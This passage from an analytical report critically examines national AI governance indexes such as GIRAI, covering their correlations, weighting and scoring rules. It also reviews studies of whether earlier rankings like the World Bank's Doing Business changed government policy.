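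His better evidence that the indexes really disagree comes from comparing their components for innovation and research, which six of the seven have. These components correlate at 0.58 on average, which is low for measures of supposedly the same thing, although the IMF's also includes economic integration. His figures on ranks are harder to interpret because the indexes cover different numbers of countries. India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart and Estonia's are 30 apart, but 32nd place is near the bottom of a list of 36 countries and near the top of a list of 183.

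### Whether the scores mostly follow national income

If rich countries score well on everything, an index of AI governance may measure little more than national wealth. Levy Yeyati writes that the correlation between income per head and the indexes is "mostly rather weak" and that high income is not necessarily a precondition for readiness. He supports this with correlations between national income and the innovation components of six indexes. These range from 0.01 for Stanford's to 0.70 for the IMF's and AGILE's, but three of the six are 0.59 or higher, which is hard to call weak.

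Levy Yeyati's own regressions contradict him more directly. A regression estimates how much a score changes, on average, when something else changes. He regressed each index's overall score on the logarithm of income per head and on whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean. Higher income went with higher scores in all seven indexes, and the relationship was statistically significant in all but Stanford's. He estimates that a country with twice another's income per head would score about 5 points more on the Oxford Insights and IMF indexes and nearly 6 points more on GIRAI. In his note to these results, he calls the relationship strong.

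For a chart related to the regressions, Levy Yeyati gives the Oxford Insights sample as 58 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean and 306 elsewhere, far more countries than exist. Some countries probably appear more than once. If the regressions include the same repeats, their results look more certain than they are, though the general pattern would probably hold.

They also complicate his argument that the indexes undervalue Latin America. He thinks producers miss much of what the region does because the documents are in Spanish or Portuguese, or because the work is informal. But language can't be the whole explanation. GIRAI's researchers work in each country and read sources in the national languages, yet their index shows the largest regional shortfall of the seven, almost 13 points after allowing for income.

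Income does not fully explain why the Oxford Insights and IMF indexes agree so closely, either. Income and region together account for 39 per cent of the variation in the Oxford Insights index and 43 per cent in the IMF index. If the two indexes had nothing else in common, their correlation could be no higher than √0.39 × √0.43, or about 0.41, but it was 0.93.

### Old data in new indexes

Some of that common ground may exist because the indexes share data. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, studied how index producers borrow from each other. He examined four established indexes of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital whose producers call them relevant to AI, and three that measure AI directly: Tortoise's, Oxford Insights' and a ranking of cities. He mapped which organisations supplied data to which index, compared the concepts behind the indicators, and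 read the reports for their narratives about AI.

The AI indexes take most of their data from existing metrics and closely resemble the older rankings. Erkkilä says this is partly because new producers have to show that their results and methods are credible, and readers will compare them with the established rankings.

Erkkilä argues that, along with the data, the new indexes took over a "policy script", meaning a diagnosis of a problem and a general set of remedies. In this script, AI is the latest in a series of technological revolutions, and countries must compete for talent and data to keep up. He finds it odd that the indexes' producers describe AI as a revolution and then recommend much the same policies as before. He worries most that the script leaves out ethics, legal limits and global regulation, which a government has little reason to consider if it thinks of AI as a contest for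 talent.

His evidence on data and concepts is good, but it does not show that any government gave ethics and regulation less priority. He studied the indexes and their reports but did not follow the ministers who read them. His choice of indexes also makes the finding more likely, since none of the seven is mainly about governance. GIRAI fits his account poorly, because 17 of its 38 indicators cover government policy on subjects such as children's rights, human oversight and redress, and use data from its own survey. But another 15 come from existing datasets, including the World Bank's, and make up 30 per cent of the score before any penalty.

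Shared data do not necessarily make two indexes agree. If two producers use the same broadband figures for 40 per cent of their scores and their own indicators for the rest, and all these parts vary equally and are unrelated, the correlation between the two indexes is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.31. If the shared figures make up 60 per cent of each score, the correlation rises to 0.69. Real indicators are usually related, which raises both correlations.

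Producers can also use different years of the same dataset, put its figures on different scales, or fill its gaps in different ways. Adeleke and colleagues usually replace a missing figure with the average for countries of similar income in the same part of the world. They did this for eight of the 15 outside indicators for Palestine and seven for Kosovo, so both scores depend partly on other countries' data.

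Agreement between indexes that share data is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a World Bank dataset overstates how well a country's laws work, every index that uses it will repeat the error, and a reader who finds the same result in three indexes may think three researchers checked it.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Even with identical data, two producers can rank countries differently if they choose different weights. Take two invented countries with scores on three pillars.

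| | First pillar | Second pillar | Third pillar | Equal weights | First pillar counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 57.5 |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 55 | 51.7 | 51.3 |

B leads when the three pillars count equally but falls behind A when the first pillar counts half and the others a quarter each. If the first pillar has weight *w* and the other two split the rest equally, A leads when 80*w* + 35(1 − *w*) > 50*w* + 52.5(1 − *w*), which means when *w* is above about 0.37. That is only slightly more than the third it has under equal weighting, and few readers could say why one weight is better than the other.

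If the first pillar measures written policy, country A has strong policy documents but little else. If the index's producer gives that pillar more weight, A's rank improves without any change in its government's conduct, and B's government has a reason to write more documents.

### How GIRAI turns policies into points

GIRAI is the best index to check closely because its producers publish the survey data and the scoring script, and they revised the 2026 edition partly to separate written policy from implementation. Government AI policy determines 60 per cent of the score. In that part, each of the 17 indicators is worth up to 22 points, with 16 for "frameworks" (laws, policies, strategies and similar documents) and six for government initiatives.

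Two invented governments illustrate this for one indicator, human oversight of AI. The first has published a non-binding strategy with no body, plan, budget or monitoring, and has run three workshops. The second has passed a binding law and set up an inspectorate, which the researchers record as one initiative. Both governments consulted outside groups, and both the strategy and the law fully cover human oversight in every sector, for public bodies and companies.

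| Item | Points available | Strategy and three workshops | Law and one inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | at least 10 | 12 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside consultation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Implementing body, plan, budget and monitoring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Covers the main elements of the subject | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Initiatives, at 2 points each | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | at least 19 | 18 |

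The government with the workshops scores at least one point higher than the government with the inspectorate. On the 100-point scale, that is 86 or more against 82. The formula counts initiatives without grading them, so an inspectorate that has shut down a dangerous system earns the same two points as a workshop.

The document itself counts for the most points. Laws, policies, strategies and white papers all get between 10 and 12 points, while a guideline gets 7 and a draft gets 1. A binding document gets only one point more than a non-binding one of the same type, and a budget for carrying out a strategy adds a quarter of a point. The government with the unfunded strategy would have scored at least 59 out of 100 on this indicator without running any workshops. These values fit poorly with the report on the results, in which Adams and colleagues repeatedly complain that too many frameworks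 are non-binding and too few institutions exist to apply them.

Some rules do penalise weak documents. A framework that exempts defence and security loses a tenth of its points, and a lone framework that applies only to public bodies, or only to private ones, loses half on most indicators. Another rule probably has an unintended effect. If researchers record two frameworks for an indicator, the formula averages their scores. A guideline can earn at most 9 points, so a government that adds one to a perfect law could lower its framework score from 16 to 12.5, even though the guideline helps officials and companies follow the law.

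There are reasons to give documents generous credit. Many governments start with a strategy and legislate later, and an index that gave no credit for early steps would score most of the world at zero. It is also easier to count initiatives consistently across 135 countries than to judge their quality. Publishing documents also does little to raise the other 40 per cent of the score.

However, some of that 40 per cent has little connection to AI oversight. The share of a country's electricity from low-carbon sources counts for 3 per cent of the score before any penalty, as much as the indicator for human oversight of AI. Kosovo scores zero on AI policy but still gets 18.6 overall, slightly more than Tajikistan, which scores 10.6 on AI policy.

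Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge GIRAI's main limit, which is that it "does not directly assess the effectiveness" of governance measures or the effects of AI systems on human rights. A foreword to the results makes the bolder claim that the index assesses whether frameworks reach people as well as whether they exist on paper. The scoring rules support the more modest description. GIRAI can show that a government acted after publishing a framework, but not whether anyone was better protected as a result.

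A smaller project handles this limit more cautiously. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compare the policies of seven countries and the European Union. They examine a government's whole set of official instruments, tie each score to the provision that supports it, and note where evidence is missing, so readers can check every judgment. They leave wealth, computing power and the size of the AI workforce out of the score. They state that they evaluate what policies provide on paper and do not estimate enforcement or outcomes. The method requires close legal reading, which would be slow for 135 countries.

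### The penalty for government misuse

GIRAI does check directly for one kind of government conduct, the use of AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Researchers searched for credible evidence of such use in seven categories, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and discriminatory public services. They found it in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

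A country keeps 96 per cent of its score if there is evidence in one category, 93 per cent if there is evidence in two, 91 per cent for three, and 90 per cent for four or more. The penalty therefore depends on the number of categories, regardless of how many people a system harmed. Adams and colleagues concede that a government responsible for serious violations may still score relatively well.

The penalty moved the Netherlands from first place to fifth. Its score before the penalty was 77.2, the highest of any country, and it lost the full 10 per cent, as China did. Adams and colleagues praise the Netherlands for its public register of government algorithms, and they accept that open countries may be at a disadvantage because researchers can find more evidence there. The indicator for disclosing government algorithms is worth at most 4 points of a country's overall score, while the penalty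 took 7.7 from the Netherlands. A government that cared only about its score might decide to keep its algorithms secret, especially if a register was likely to expose several kinds of misuse.

### What the robustness tests cover

Adeleke and colleagues tested how much GIRAI's ranking depends on their own choices by recalculating it in 47 ways, with different scales, weights and methods of averaging. The top and bottom of the ranking changed little, and Norway was first throughout the published range. The middle was less stable. In the models closest to GIRAI's own method, about 35 per cent of countries moved by more than ten places.

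GIRAI ranks South Africa 77th, but its published range for the country runs from 48th to 79th. South Africa scores 10.8 on AI policy, 43.7 on civil society and 62.7 on background conditions. Ethiopia scores higher on policy (33.6) but lower on civil society (0.9) and background conditions (37.0). Ethiopia leads by 31.3 to 29.7 under GIRAI's weights, but South Africa would lead by 39.1 to 23.8 if the three pillars counted equally. Whether South Africa governs AI better than Ethiopia therefore depends on how much a reader thinks written policy should count.

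The published ranges come from only 15 of the 47 models and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. They also exclude every model that uses geometric averages, and those models changed the ranking most. An ordinary average gives a country with scores of 80 and 20 the same result, 50, as a country with two scores of 50. A geometric average, the square root of 80 × 20, gives the first country only 40 because unequal scores lower the result. Adeleke and colleagues explain that their data contain many zeros, which make these models unstable, and that ordinary averages suit a young field. But strength in one part of oversight capacity cannot make up for weakness in another, so the excluded models may be more relevant for judging it.

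Adeleke and colleagues call this exercise an independent audit. But one of their co-authors, Daniela Benavente, also helped write the guide to the auditing tool, and Adams and colleagues thank her for the statistical review of the index, so the review was evidently not entirely separate from the team. The open data partly make up for this, since outsiders can repeat the calculations. A more basic limit is that all 47 models start from the same evidence. If researchers in some country mistook a dormant committee for a working one, every model would include the mistake, and the country's rank might still look stable.

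### What GIRAI's percentages count

The average score for 2026 is about 35 out of 100. The average is 27 in what Adams and colleagues call the Global South (developing economies) and 55 in the Global North (developed ones). The scale depends on the producers' choices, so a score of 35 does not mean that governments have done 35 per cent of what they should. The average for AI policy is about 28, and its 60 per cent weight means it contributes roughly 17 of the 35 points. The rest comes from civil society and background conditions, so the score is not only about AI.

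Adams and colleagues also report evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases with an active framework, and in 45 per cent of such cases in the Global South. A "case" is one country paired with one of the 17 policy indicators, so there are 2,295 possible cases. About 960 of them (42 per cent) have a framework, and researchers found at least one related government initiative in about 530 of those. The 55 per cent figure does not mean that 55 per cent of countries, or of laws, have working oversight.

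One training course is enough for a case to count as implemented. The researchers found training courses and workshops, the most common activity, in 70 countries, but independent oversight bodies in only 28 and systems for monitoring and evaluation in 22. The 55 per cent figure therefore probably overstates enforcement. It could also understate enforcement by some governments, because the researchers relied on public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025 and would have missed unpublished inspections.

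The third headline figure is that 78 per cent of framework cases in the Global South are non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. This is also a share of cases, and one document can produce many cases. If a country has one voluntary strategy that covers nine subjects and one binding law that covers one other subject, 90 per cent of its cases are non-binding but only half of its documents are. Elsewhere, Adams and colleagues count documents for the whole world and give 150 non-binding out of 197 in one place and 164 out of 215 in another, both about 76 per cent.

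These distinctions are easily lost. The launch notice, EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, includes the condition that the 55 per cent figure applies where frameworks are active. Financial Nigeria omitted the condition and reported that 78 per cent of frameworks in the Global South were non-binding. Adams and colleagues make the same mistake when they write that 42 per cent of the Global North's "frameworks" are non-binding.

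Much of the contrast between North and South comes from the European Union's AI Act. GIRAI's researchers accept EU laws as binding frameworks for member states on ten indicators, so the Act raises the scores of 21 countries at once and accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability since the first edition. The Act takes effect in stages. By September 2025 its bans on certain practices applied, but most of its duties for high-risk systems did not, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that a later EU regulation revised the schedule for several of them. A member state could therefore gain points for binding rules that no regulator could yet enforce.

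The result most relevant to oversight is that only 18 per cent of countries have a framework requiring government bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the lowest share for any of the 17 policy indicators. This is also a count of rules on paper, so the share of countries where citizens can find out which systems their government uses may be even lower.

GIRAI's figures show that AI policy documents are spreading fastest where binding rules are scarce. Between the two editions, the average number of subjects covered by a Global South country's frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7, mostly through voluntary instruments. Governments publishing documents to raise their scores would produce this pattern, and the scoring rules show that doing so would work. But the same pattern would appear if governments began with a strategy because they didn't yet have the staff to enforce a law, or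 if they were reacting to the arrival of ChatGPT and had never heard of GIRAI. Checking scores and methods can show that an index would reward publishing documents, but not whether any government published them for that reason.

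## Studies of whether earlier rankings changed national policy

To find out whether a ranking changed a government's behaviour, researchers must compare that behaviour with what the government did before the ranking existed, or with what similar unranked governments did in the same years. Most AI indexes are too new for either comparison. Older assessments of business rules, human trafficking, foreign aid and schooling allow at least rough comparisons, and the most evidence concerns the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking.

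### Business rules before and after 2006

The World Bank published its first Doing Business report in 2003 to show how hard it was for small and medium-sized companies to comply with regulations. The Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group reviewed the exercise in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022). The Bank took a standard case, such as a warehouse that needs a building permit, and asked local lawyers, accountants and freight forwarders how many steps and days it would take and what fees it would involve in the country's largest city. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, 62.5 per cent of the score came from measures on which a lower figure was better. Another 25.6 per cent depended on whether some legal, regulatory or institutional feature existed, and only 11.9 per cent on results observed in practice. The Bank discontinued the ranking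 in 2021 after irregularities were found in its data.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether governments were quicker to cut the burdens of starting a company after the Bank first ranked every country in 2006. They followed four measures in 134 countries: the minimum capital a founder had to pay in, the official cost, the number of procedures and the number of days. In their regressions, they controlled for each measure's value the year before, national income, growth, democracy, World Bank loans and fixed differences between countries.

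In the first set of regressions, all four burdens are lower from 2006 on. But governments had already been cutting them, so the second set adds a steady yearly trend and estimates how far each burden fell below that trend. The table converts both sets of estimates into percentages.

| Burden of starting a company | Change from 2006 | Change beyond the yearly trend | Statistical support for the second figure |
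|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −9.7% | 0.0% | Not significant |
| Cost | −10.9% | −5.1% | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Procedures | −3.5% | −1.9% | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Days | −8.2% | −3.2% | Not significant |

Doshi and colleagues find a break in the trend for cost and procedures, but calling it clear, as they do, overstates the evidence. Both results meet only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, and the results for the other two measures meet none of them.

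They also call the effects modest, which is fair for a single year but may understate the total, because each year's figure depends heavily on the last and small effects accumulate. For procedures, about 0.805 of one year's value (on a logarithmic scale) carries over to the next, so the long-run effect is 0.0192 / (1 − 0.805), or about 0.098. That is a fall of about 9 per cent, so a country that required ten procedures would eventually require about nine. The same calculation for cost gives a fall of about 15 per cent.

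The main weakness is that the Bank ranked every country at once, which left no unranked countries for comparison. Anything else that sped up deregulation around the world after 2006, such as cheaper software for registering companies online, would produce the same result. But the Bank had already put data online in 2002, issued a report on 145 countries in 2004 and listed the best and worst performers in 2005. If governments began reacting to those releases, the comparison with 2006 makes the effect look too small. The lack of a comparison group could make it look too large, and the data aren't enough to determine which error is larger.

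Officials' actions and statements are better evidence of motive. Within a year of the first full ranking, the governments of Algeria, Burkina Faso, Malawi, Mali, and São Tomé and Príncipe had reportedly asked the Bank how to improve their standing, which is different from asking how to regulate well. Doshi and colleagues also collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to a target rank. An Indonesian minister said his ministry had written a regulation in response to the Bank's survey. The stories cover only governments that talked about the index, so they can't show how common such reactions were, but the reactions are hard to explain without the ranking.

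By 2015, more than 50 governments had a committee that used the World Bank's Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, those countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the rest made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Countries with a committee also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others. Doshi and colleagues infer that the committees chose reforms strategically.

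The committees may have led to the reforms, but nobody recorded when the committees began, so some may have started afterward. A government already keen on deregulation would probably have set up a committee too. A committee could also have achieved a high return per reform either by reading the scoring rules closely or by being good at its job. Doshi and colleagues report that they looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it. They take no position on whether the reforms were good.

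### What counted as a reform

In these studies, a reform is a change in the rules that the Bank's informants said applied to a standard case. The Independent Evaluation Group found that the Bank often credited a government with a reform as soon as it issued a law or regulation, before anyone had carried it out.

The evaluators also compared the Bank's figures with what companies reported in surveys. The correlation was 0.42 for the time needed to import goods, 0.35 for exports, 0.23 for construction permits and 0.10 for an electricity connection. Some of this gap arises because the standard case describes one sort of company in one or two cities, while the surveys cover many sorts. But some reflects obstacles that the Bank's figures missed. In one country, the government had thoroughly streamlined construction permits, yet businesses told the evaluators that the process still ended with a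 meeting with an official who expected a bribe.

Official rules could also look worse than daily practice. The Bank's estimates of how long it took to get permits and electricity connections were on average longer than the times companies reported. Doshi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, in which some companies in countries with poor ranks for permit rules got their permits faster than companies in countries with better ranks. A government could therefore climb the ranking by shortening the official procedure without changing how long applicants waited.

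The evidence from 2006 thus supports only the claim that a ranking can make governments change their written rules. An AI assessment would have to do more than that to improve oversight capacity.

### How investors reacted to a rank

Doshi and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of a country's rank from that of its underlying business conditions, which isn't possible with ordinary investment data. They recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States, all with more than five years in the industry, and asked how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same four figures, taken from India: growth of 7 per cent, inflation of 6 per cent, unemployment of 10 per cent and income of $6,000 per person. One group also saw that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, a second saw that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no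 rank.

On a seven-point scale, investors who saw a rank of 30 gave answers 1.13 points higher on average than those who saw a rank of 130, which is about 19 per cent of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. Doshi and her colleagues' phrase "19% more likely" to recommend refers to this difference on the scale, not to the chance that anyone invests.

Most of the effect came from the bad rank, 130. Investors who saw no rank scored only 0.15 points below the group that saw 30, a difference that chance could easily produce, but 0.98 points above the group that saw 130. The 0.98-point gap is less certain than the article's text suggests, because it shrinks to 0.59 points and misses the usual 5 per cent threshold once the analysis controls for the investors' industry, strategy, title, experience and guesses about where the country was. The gap between the groups that saw 30 and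 130 holds in every test.

Participants in the experiment had only four facts besides the ranking, so the ranking would naturally matter to them, whereas real investors have hundreds of facts. Doshi and colleagues say explicitly that the experiment does not prove that a better rank brings in more money. The result does make it plausible that ministers are right to fear a bad rank. It does not show how investors would react to a poor rank for AI oversight.

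In a separate experiment, Indian citizens learned that their country ranked 130th, and the rank they saw for China varied. Seeing a high rank for China made them consider India's rank more important and give higher priority to improving the business climate. Voters may dislike losing to a rival even if they know nothing about company registration.

### India's campaign to climb the ranking

The Bank's index was unusually prominent in Indian politics. Narendra Modi blamed the previous government for the country's low rank during his campaign for prime minister, and after winning office in 2014 he set a target of 50th place, later raised to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the department for industrial policy published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government adopted many of them. It cut the time to register a business from 27 days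 to one, moved licence applications online and exempted several kinds of business from licensing.

The central government then gave the states a 98-point plan and, with the Bank's help, ranked them on how much of it they had carried out. Before an election in Bihar, Modi's finance minister used the state's 21st place against its chief minister. Officials also lobbied the Bank's team for better scores. When India rose 30 places to 100th in the Bank's own ranking, Modi devoted a major speech to it, and his opponent Rahul Gandhi told the government to ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them.

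The timing, the near-copy of the sub-indicators and Modi's own statements make a strong case that the ranking influenced policy. Doshi and colleagues concede that Modi would have pursued reforms anyway, so the ranking probably affected which reforms India made more than whether it made any. India's climb in the ranking is poor evidence of how much changed, because the Bank revised all its indicators between the 2015 and 2017 editions, and the Center for Global Development's *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* called the published numbers not credible.

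India had reached 63rd by the 2020 edition, but business groups and foreign investors told the Independent Evaluation Group that they did not feel the benefits, partly because the index left out land, labour, bureaucracy and weak competition. The government had also rewritten its insolvency framework, but business associations still complained that the courts were slow and cumbersome. Registration was easier to fix than the courts because a few officials could change the form and the website.

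A government could just as easily turn an AI index with published scoring rules into a list of 46 proposals. Whether the list improved oversight would depend on whether the index measured the right things.

### What ten governments did with the indicators

The Independent Evaluation Group covered 2010 to 2020 and did ten country case studies, so its evidence is broader than the Indian example, though it also has no comparison group. It found that governments often first came to the Bank to discuss business regulation because of the ranking. A president or minister would see a low rank and ask for help, and the Bank would reply with a memorandum listing changes that would raise the score.

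The evaluators reviewed ten of these memoranda. They found much useful, practical advice, but the recommendations rarely drew on any other source, so they risked missing a country's larger problems. Some of the recommended practices did not suit the country's stage of development or administrative capacity. The danger of copying institutions was very direct here because the organisation that awarded the points also suggested what to copy.

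Most governments created or strengthened an agency to lead the work. Rwanda's unit drew up a plan each year, and a parliamentary committee could fast-track the laws it needed. Morocco set up a committee that reported to the prime minister, used the indicators to co-ordinate ministries, and later took up subjects and regions that the index didn't cover. The Independent Evaluation Group found that work spread beyond the indicators in several countries, but not in Afghanistan. So a body created to raise a score can go on to do other work. Morocco's committee may have lasted because the prime minister backed it from the start.

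Higher ranks went with better conditions for companies only some of the time:

- Morocco rose from 128th in the 2010 edition to 53rd in the 2020 edition, but growth and job creation slowed. A Bank specialist saw no correlation between the climb and "the daily life of enterprises".
- Rwanda made seven recorded reforms to credit and rose to fourth in the world on that indicator. In a 2019 survey, only 12 per cent of its firms reported bank financing for investment.
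- Russia went from 182nd to 26th for construction permits, while some measures of constraints got worse in business surveys.

Governments also sometimes made useful reforms that did not improve their indicators. The Independent Evaluation Group reviewed 38 of the Bank's country strategies that included work related to the index. It judged that 74 per cent had wholly or mostly achieved their reform objectives, but only 45 per cent also showed better indicators. A flat score therefore does not always mean that a government's reforms failed.

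The evaluators tried to link changes in the indicators to growth, employment, trade or foreign investment, but many correlations disappeared once they accounted for other explanations. They decided not to publish estimates of their own. African Business' *World Bank's Doing Business index did not boost growth, says new study* (2023) describes a later study that found no effect on growth. The researchers suspected that governments had concentrated on measured items that had little effect on the economy. Their example was the 2020 ranking, which put Rwanda 38th and the Netherlands 42nd.

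That example is weaker evidence of gaming than it seems. Rwanda may really have had simpler procedures than the Netherlands while being a harder place to run a company, in which case the index was too narrow and nobody had cheated. A lack of growth does not show gaming either, because a government can sincerely simplify registration and get little growth if most of its companies lack electricity or skilled workers. The evaluators also found 103 rigorous studies of reforms in the areas the index covered, and 85 per cent of them associated the reforms with some benefit.

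Neither null result contradicts the finding that governments responded to being ranked. They make it harder to assume that the response did much good.

### Trafficking laws and the American watch list

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that puts countries in three tiers by their efforts against human trafficking, and in 2004 it added a watch list between the second and third tiers. Kelley and Simmons used data from 2000 to 2011 to test whether being in the report, or getting a bad grade in it, led governments to make trafficking a crime, which is harder than introducing a new registration form. They counted a law only if it covered both sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children and set minimum sentences of three to five years. Of the 160 countries in their main analysis, 107 passed such a law.

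They estimated the hazard of criminalization, roughly the chance that a country without such a law passes one in a given year. It was 3.6 to 3.9 times as high for countries in the report as for those outside it, after allowing for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, the laws of neighbouring countries and ratification of the UN's trafficking protocol. If a country outside the report had a 5 per cent chance of passing a law each year, its chance of passing one within five years would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). With a hazard 3.6 times as high, the five-year chance would be about 60 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁸).

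| Grade in the report | Hazard, as a multiple of that for countries outside it |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (best) | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 |
| Tier 3 (worst) | 7.2 to 8.2 |

Countries outside the report are a doubtful comparison group because, until 2009, the State Department included only countries for which it had reliable information about more than 100 cases. Those left out had either little trafficking or little information about it. Comparing countries within the report avoids most of this problem. Countries on the watch list passed laws at more than two and a half times the rate of those in Tier 2, which suggests that the bad grade mattered, not just the attention that came with being in the report.

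The State Department did not assign grades at random. Kelley and Simmons found that it gave bad grades more often to countries with more corruption and fewer civil liberties, and that countries with fewer civil liberties were slower to pass these laws. So the department was not, on the whole, choosing countries that were already likely to pass them. One exception is Jordan, which the United States apparently moved to the watch list to speed up a law that had long been in preparation, so the grade may have led Jordan to pass the law sooner but did not put it on the agenda. The results also held without the European Union's members and without the report's first four years.

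The results for Tier 1 are harder to explain, because its members had no bad grade to be ashamed of and still legislated faster than countries in Tier 2. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these countries wanted to keep their good grade. They may also have been well-run countries that would have acted anyway. If so, monitoring does not explain all of the difference between countries inside and outside the report.

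US aid seems to have mattered less than one might expect. From 2004, the United States could withhold aid from countries with bad grades, but it rarely did. Even among countries that received no US aid, those in the report tended to pass laws sooner than those left out. Countries that passed laws did not receive more aid afterwards.

The study measures whether countries passed a law, and does not count arrests, prosecutions or people freed. Kelley and Simmons rightly argue that a law often makes enforcement possible, and they add that it may raise expectations that politicians find hard to ignore. An AI index would have to require a statute with specified powers to have the same kind of effect, but GIRAI's scoring rules barely distinguish binding documents from voluntary ones.

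### Small producers and targets that crowd out other work

The United States and the World Bank are powerful enough that governments might have listened to them without any ranking. Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, studied the Aid Transparency Index, which grades aid agencies on what they disclose about their spending. Publish What You Fund, the small British campaign group that compiles the index, has no such power. Honig and Weaver compared donors' transparency before and after the group began grading them, using data from 2006 to 2013, and conducted more than 150 interviews.

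Honig and Weaver concluded that the index changed some donors' behaviour, mainly through the agencies' own staff, who absorbed professional norms, learned from the exercise and felt pressure from their peers elsewhere. They emphasise that the response varied a good deal between agencies. The donors in the index were not a random sample, and donors were also promising one another greater openness at the time, so a before-and-after comparison probably overstates the index's effect. The interviews help to show how the grades worked inside an agency, although people who have spent months on an index may overrate its influence.

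Publish What You Fund works closely with a small number of organisations. Weaver (2020) notes in *The promise* that its 2020 index covered 47 donors on 35 indicators and involved peer review and hundreds of hours of checking and follow-up. She treats disclosure as a step towards better and more accountable aid, which the index had yet to deliver.

In *When Does Transparency Improve Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks (2019) used records of 23,000 aid projects in 148 countries to study policies that give people a formal right to request information from public institutions. They argue that such policies improve an institution's performance only when something prevents officials from evading the requests. A register of government algorithms poses the same problem. If a ministry can leave a system off the register without being penalised, an assessment that rewards the register will reward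 that ministry too.

A target can also draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. The United Nations' Millennium Development Goals called for every child to complete primary school but set no comparable target for secondary enrolment. In a 2019 article on enrolment in 114 countries, James Bisbee, James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland found that governments shifted from secondary towards primary schooling. The shift was largest in secretive and undemocratic countries and smaller where citizens could hold the government to account.

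This is the closest parallel in these studies to the ministry that moves its inspectors to writing documents. The parallel is imperfect because the goals were not a ranking and came with a great deal of aid and campaigning. The shift was not necessarily a mistake either, since a country with many children out of primary school has good reason to start there. But a government facing an AI index has a similar choice between measured and unmeasured work. The pattern in education suggests that the temptation to favor measured work is strongest where parliament and the press are weakest, which is also where nobody else is likely to notice that an AI regulator has stopped inspecting.

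### What officials said influenced them

All these studies look at assessments one at a time, and mostly at famous ones. Takaaki Masaki and Bradley Parks instead used a 2014 survey of officials in more than 100 low- and middle-income countries, who reported which outside assessments had influenced their governments' reforms. Officials tended to credit assessments of their own country more than comparisons across many countries. If the same is true for AI, UNESCO's RAM, which assesses individual countries, may influence reforms more than international rankings do.

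By contrast, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group cites its own earlier finding that governments took up the Doing Business ranking far more often than the Bank's country studies based on surveys of firms. Those studies were diagnostics that measured what companies actually experienced, which the ranking measured badly.

The two results may concern different questions. A low rank gets a president's attention, but the official who then writes the reform may get more help from a detailed report. Officials may also be more willing to say that careful advice persuaded them than to admit that a ranking embarrassed them. Self-reports can't distinguish between these possibilities or show what a government would have done without an assessment.

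### When rankings moved policy, and how AI assessments compare

Doshi and colleagues counted online media mentions of eight comparable business indexes between 2010 and 2017, and the World Bank's ranking had 65 per cent of them. No ranking that deals mainly with AI oversight comes from an organisation as well known as the Bank. UNESCO is as well known but does not rank countries, the IMF's index is about adoption, and GIRAI and CAIDP's index come from much smaller organisations. Governments can also choose which AI index to cite. American officials, for example, can cite their country's flattering rank from Oxford Insights and ignore CAIDP's rating.

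The Aid Transparency Index is evidence that a small organization can influence the people it grades if they belong to one profession and care about one another's opinions. AI regulators might become such a group, but many countries currently have no AI regulator. An organization that covers 135 countries also can't give each one the attention that Publish What You Fund, which produces the index, gives 47 donors.

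Influential rankings also tended to reach people with money or votes. Governments believed that investors read the Bank's ranking, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation used some of the ranking's indicators when it awarded aid. Scores for AI oversight have no obvious equivalent audience of investors or donors. Voters are a more realistic source of pressure, given how Indians reacted to China's rank. But a public worried about falling behind a rival in AI will probably demand more data centres and start-ups, which a government could provide without overseeing AI more closely.

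Governments moved fastest on simple measures that one ministry could change. The Independent Evaluation Group found that the Bank's projects succeeded less often in enforcing contracts, registering property and resolving insolvency, all of which require deep changes to institutions. A national AI strategy is one of the simple measures, because one ministry can write it within a year. Setting up an AI inspectorate is more like reforming insolvency, because it can't work unless parliament, the finance ministry, other agencies and judges all do their part. If governments respond to AI indexes as they responded to the Bank's, they will produce strategies first and may stop there.

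Doing Business is a poor analogy for AI readiness assessments because most of its points rewarded governments for removing steps, fees and delays. Once a registry stops requiring a document, the change is largely complete, and it may save the government money. Overseeing AI requires a state to add powers, staff and costs, against the wishes of some of the companies and ministries it would inspect. The State Department's trafficking rankings are a closer parallel, since the department used them to press governments to take on new duties. But the department could name a specific crime and the sentences it wanted to see. There is no equally settled model of an AI law, and a country may have good reasons to spread AI oversight among its existing regulators, so it is harder to set a minimum standard for every government.

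## Investigations of manipulated data and reforms on paper

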